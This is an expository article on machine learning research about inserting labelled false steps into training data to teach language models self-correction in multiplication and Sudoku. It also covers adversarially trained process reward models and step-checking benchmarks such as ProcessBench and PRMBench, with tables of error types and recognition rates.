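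This is their example for 1234 × 5678. The loss here measures how improbable the model finds the text it is supposed to write.

| Step | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|
| 1234 × 8 = 9872 | Yes |
| 1234 × 7 = 8638 | Yes |
| 1234 × 6 = 7404 | Yes |
| 1234 × 5 = 6170 | Yes |
| 9872 + 86,380 = 106,252 | No |
| "Ah! I made a mistake" | Yes |
| 9872 + 86,380 = 96,252 | Yes |
| 96,252 + 740,400 = 836,652 | Yes |
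| 836,652 + 6,170,000 = 7,006,652 | Yes |

Leaving the false step out of the loss serves the same purpose as the low weight in ChauffeurNet. The step stays in the model's context, so the model can learn what errors look like without being trained to write them.

The error in the example is a false carry. In the leftmost column, 8 plus a carried 1 makes 9, but the generator treats it as 10. This is one of the six types of arithmetic error that Wu and colleagues chose after reading mistakes by Qwen2.5 and another model, which they did not use in the main experiment. Only the carry error in the table is theirs, and the other examples are invented.

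| Error type | Share in addition steps | Share in other steps | 96,252 might become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or omit a carry where a column sums to 9 or 10 | 50% | 0% | 106,252 |
| Add a random number from −10 to 10 | 2.5% | 5% | 96,259 |
| Add a random number from −100 to 100 | 2.5% | 5% | 96,205 |
| Replace one digit | 12.5% | 25% | 91,252 |
| Replace one digit with another at most 2 away | 12.5% | 25% | 96,452 |
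| Replace two neighbouring digits | 20% | 40% | 96,832 |

They set these shares by adjusting them until the extra model's final accuracy stopped improving, not by counting errors. This tuned the generator for usefulness rather than realism.

For Sudoku, half of the false steps broke a rule of the puzzle or named a cell that doesn't exist. The other half filled a cell that still had more than one possible number. Using only the first kind did not teach the models to correct errors.

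### Recognition of inserted and natural errors

The main test measured whether the models could correct a mistake immediately. Wu and colleagues cut off a faulty solution just after its first error and asked the model that had been trained on false steps to continue. The model was counted as recognizing the error if its next step admitted the mistake, and as correcting it if the step after that was also right. The faulty solutions contained either inserted errors or natural ones made by the version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

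| Model and task | Measure | Inserted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognition | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Correction | 99% | 40% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Recognition | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognition | 94% | 8% |

Wu and colleagues call the natural errors on-policy, though strictly speaking a sister model made them. The model trained on false steps may make somewhat different mistakes, which the test doesn't cover.

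The drop is puzzling because the inserted multiplication errors looked very realistic. The generator reproduced 95.3% of Qwen2.5's errors exactly, 99.0% of Gemma's and 96.0% of Llama's. Earlier cases showed that coverage is easy to achieve, but here the error frequencies were also close to the real ones. For 70% of Qwen2.5's errors, the generator gave the exact wrong answer a probability of more than 15%.

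Only the carry rule can produce a probability that high, because each of the other rules spreads its probability over dozens of possible results. At least 70% of Qwen2.5's errors must therefore have been wrong carries, the type that the generator inserted most often in additions. Qwen2.5 was trained on many errors of this type but still corrected only two in five natural errors. Nobody measured coverage for Sudoku, so an unrealistic Sudoku generator may by itself explain the fall from 94% to 8%.

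When Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it often acknowledged the mistake and then repeated the same wrong answer. Wu and colleagues say in their discussion that this almost always happens when the model acknowledges an error without correcting it, but their results show a lower rate. Repeats made up 25% of all failed corrections, or about 15% of all cases. Qwen2.5 acknowledged but failed to correct 38% of the errors, so these figures imply that only about two in five of those failures were repeats.

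### Small gains in accuracy

Training on false steps raised multiplication accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. On Sudoku, accuracy rose by roughly 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 but did not rise for Gemma 3. With 1,000 test problems, the margin of error is at most about ±3 points, so the two Sudoku gains are larger than the random choice of problems would explain.

A large gain was unlikely on multiplication. Qwen2.5 already got 92% of the problems right after training on correct solutions. If each failed solution had one error and the model fixed 40% of these errors, accuracy would rise by only about 3 points. Llama 3.2 started at 2%, and its solutions probably contained so many errors that fixing one rarely made the answer correct.

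Qwen2.5's Sudoku gain of about 10 points is harder to explain as self-correction. The model detected only 8% of natural errors immediately, so immediate corrections could have fixed fewer than 8% of the failed puzzles, which is too few to account for the gain. Training on labelled mistakes may have made the model less likely to make them, or the model may have caught some several steps later, which the test didn't count.

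### Why realistic errors were not enough

Wu and colleagues conclude that a model's errors depend on context in ways the generator misses. The position of the errors is probably a large part of that context. The generator placed false steps at random, and Qwen2.5 could do most of the steps in a multiplication, but Qwen2.5's natural errors were all at steps where its own calculation had gone wrong.

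This would make inserted errors much easier to catch. If the model calculates 9872 + 86,380 as 96,252, an inserted 106,252 conflicts with its result. If the model also gets 106,252, nothing looks wrong, and a second attempt is likely to produce the same answer. The coverage test couldn't detect this difference because it drew the synthetic errors at the step where the model had erred, so it compared only the form of the errors and not their position.

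Wu and colleagues tried more complex ways of choosing the positions, which they don't describe, and saw no improvement. A clearer test would insert the same carry error at steps the model usually gets right and at steps it usually gets wrong, then compare the recognition rates.

This problem is less severe in driving. A car half a metre too far to the left needs the same steering whether a program put it there or it drifted there. The driving network also has no particular weakness at that spot, whereas a language model's wrong step is a sign that the step is hard for it.

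Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models missed their own errors because checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it. They added Sudoku because a wrong move there should be easy to spot by looking along the row, column and block. Two of the models gained more accuracy on Sudoku than on multiplication, which suggests that easy checking helps somewhat. But recognition still fell sharply on natural errors, so difficult checking is probably not the whole problem.

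The Sudoku test is not entirely clean, because half of the inserted errors were moves that filled a cell too early, and such a move may break no rule. To recognise one as an error, the model has to work out which other numbers were still possible, which is most of the work of finding the right move.

Adding randomness to the choice of words made little difference to the gap, and neither did giving the admission and the correction up to twice the weight in training. The researchers also tried asking language models to write more natural errors, but the models often wrote that they were making a mistake or produced implausible errors. Similarly, models asked openly for bugs wrote poor exercises for coding agents.

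Wu and colleagues write that inserted errors do not match the performance of reinforcement learning, but they report no results for a model trained with reinforcement learning on these tasks. They do cite 2024 work by Kumar and colleagues, which linked poor self-correction to the same mismatch between the errors in training data and the errors a model makes itself.

The models are also tiny by current standards. A larger model may have several ways to do the same calculation and so be less likely to repeat its mistake. Both tasks have steps that a short program can check, which makes the measurements unusually exact.

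### Inserted errors in pretraining

An earlier experiment had a much better result. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in a school. The arithmetic is easy, and the main difficulty is putting the steps in the right order. The most common mistake is starting to calculate a quantity before the values it depends on are known.

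The researchers inserted this mistake into the training solutions and followed each one with a correction. They compared the resulting models with ones trained on the same amount of error-free text. The models trained with errors solved more problems, even when about half of the steps had a false start before them. Within the range tested, adding more errors generally improved the results. Excluding the false steps from the loss was unnecessary, because the models still wrote mostly correct solutions.

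Unrealistic errors worked nearly as well as carefully constructed ones. In one version, the generator put a random later step from the same solution before the current one and labelled it a mistake. Some of these steps were acceptable where they were placed, since the order of certain steps doesn't matter.

The timing of the training may partly explain the contrast with Wu and colleagues. Ye and colleagues gave the same kind of data to a model already trained on error-free solutions. Fine-tuning only a small set of added parameters brought no significant improvement. Fine-tuning all the parameters helped, but only with a large amount of data. Wu and colleagues also started from already trained models, and their training included about 100,000 false steps.

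The kind of mistake also matters. After naming a quantity to calculate, a model can check whether it has the values it needs and, if it doesn't, pick another quantity. But to correct an addition error, it has to do the same addition again. Inserted errors may therefore teach a model to abandon a bad choice more easily than to redo a calculation it can't do reliably.

Even in this favourable setting, detection was less accurate on the models' own errors than on average. Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether a quantity was ready to calculate. It was right 99% of the time over all quantities, but only about 60% of the time on the first false step in the model's own faulty solutions.

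### Training and testing separate checkers

Inserted errors have been more useful for training a separate checker, called a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The checker doesn't have to write the correct step, and it usually scores another model's work, so it is less likely to miss the errors that model misses.

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained a checker against an error generator that adapts to it. Both are 8-billion-parameter language models. The generator rewrites a correct step and receives a reward that depends on the result.

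| Outcome | Reward for the generator | Reward for the checker |
|---|---|---|
| The step is wrong and the checker accepts it | +1 | −1 |
| The step is wrong and the checker rejects it | 0 | +1 |
| The step is still correct and the checker accepts it | −1 | +1 |
| The step is still correct and the checker rejects it | −1 | −1 |

The penalty for correct steps keeps the generator from earning reward for harmless rewordings. The generator is rewarded for producing errors the checker misses, and the checker then trains on those errors. Half of the checker's training examples are correct steps. The other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so the checker doesn't forget how to catch older errors.

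The generator at first miscounted the odd faces in a problem about rolling a die. Late in training, it made a subtler mistake, taking a plain average of probabilities where the problem required a weighted one. A program decides whether a rewritten step is wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with the reference solution. This check could label an unusual but valid step as an error.

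Juneja and colleagues used the checker to guide four larger models through mathematics problems, with up to five attempts at each step. They claim an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best checker trained in another way, and 5.3 points on a set of Indian engineering entrance problems. However, their published averages do not match the individual scores, which give gains of about 2.3 and 3.1 points when the averages are recalculated.

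The checker also agreed with human judgments of individual steps better than competing checkers did. It still missed some errors, such as applying a theorem without checking its conditions. In one case, it accepted a test for alternating series on a series whose terms don't alternate. The generator had probably never produced such errors, and its ability to adapt to the checker doesn't help with errors it can't produce.

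*SPC* (2025) describes a similar contest, in which one model writes deceptive steps and another learns to detect them. It reports that the second model did well on three tests of step-by-step checking, and describes using it to improve other models' solutions.

A checker trained this way needs to be tested on natural errors. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes ProcessBench, a test made up of various language models' solutions to problems ranging from school to olympiad level. Each solution is labeled with its first wrong step or as having none. The test's F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones, instead of precision and recall. A checker that finds the first error in 40% of faulty solutions and accepts 90% of correct ones scores about 55%, and one that accepts everything scores zero.

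An average like this can hide a weakness with one kind of mistake. *PRMBench* (2025) therefore reports results by type of error, including redundant steps and steps that contradict earlier ones. It has 6,216 examples with 83,456 labelled steps.

Labels on real solutions still make a large difference. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the best checker on ProcessBench was trained with a large set of additional step labels, while a checker trained on automatically guessed labels had a very low F1.
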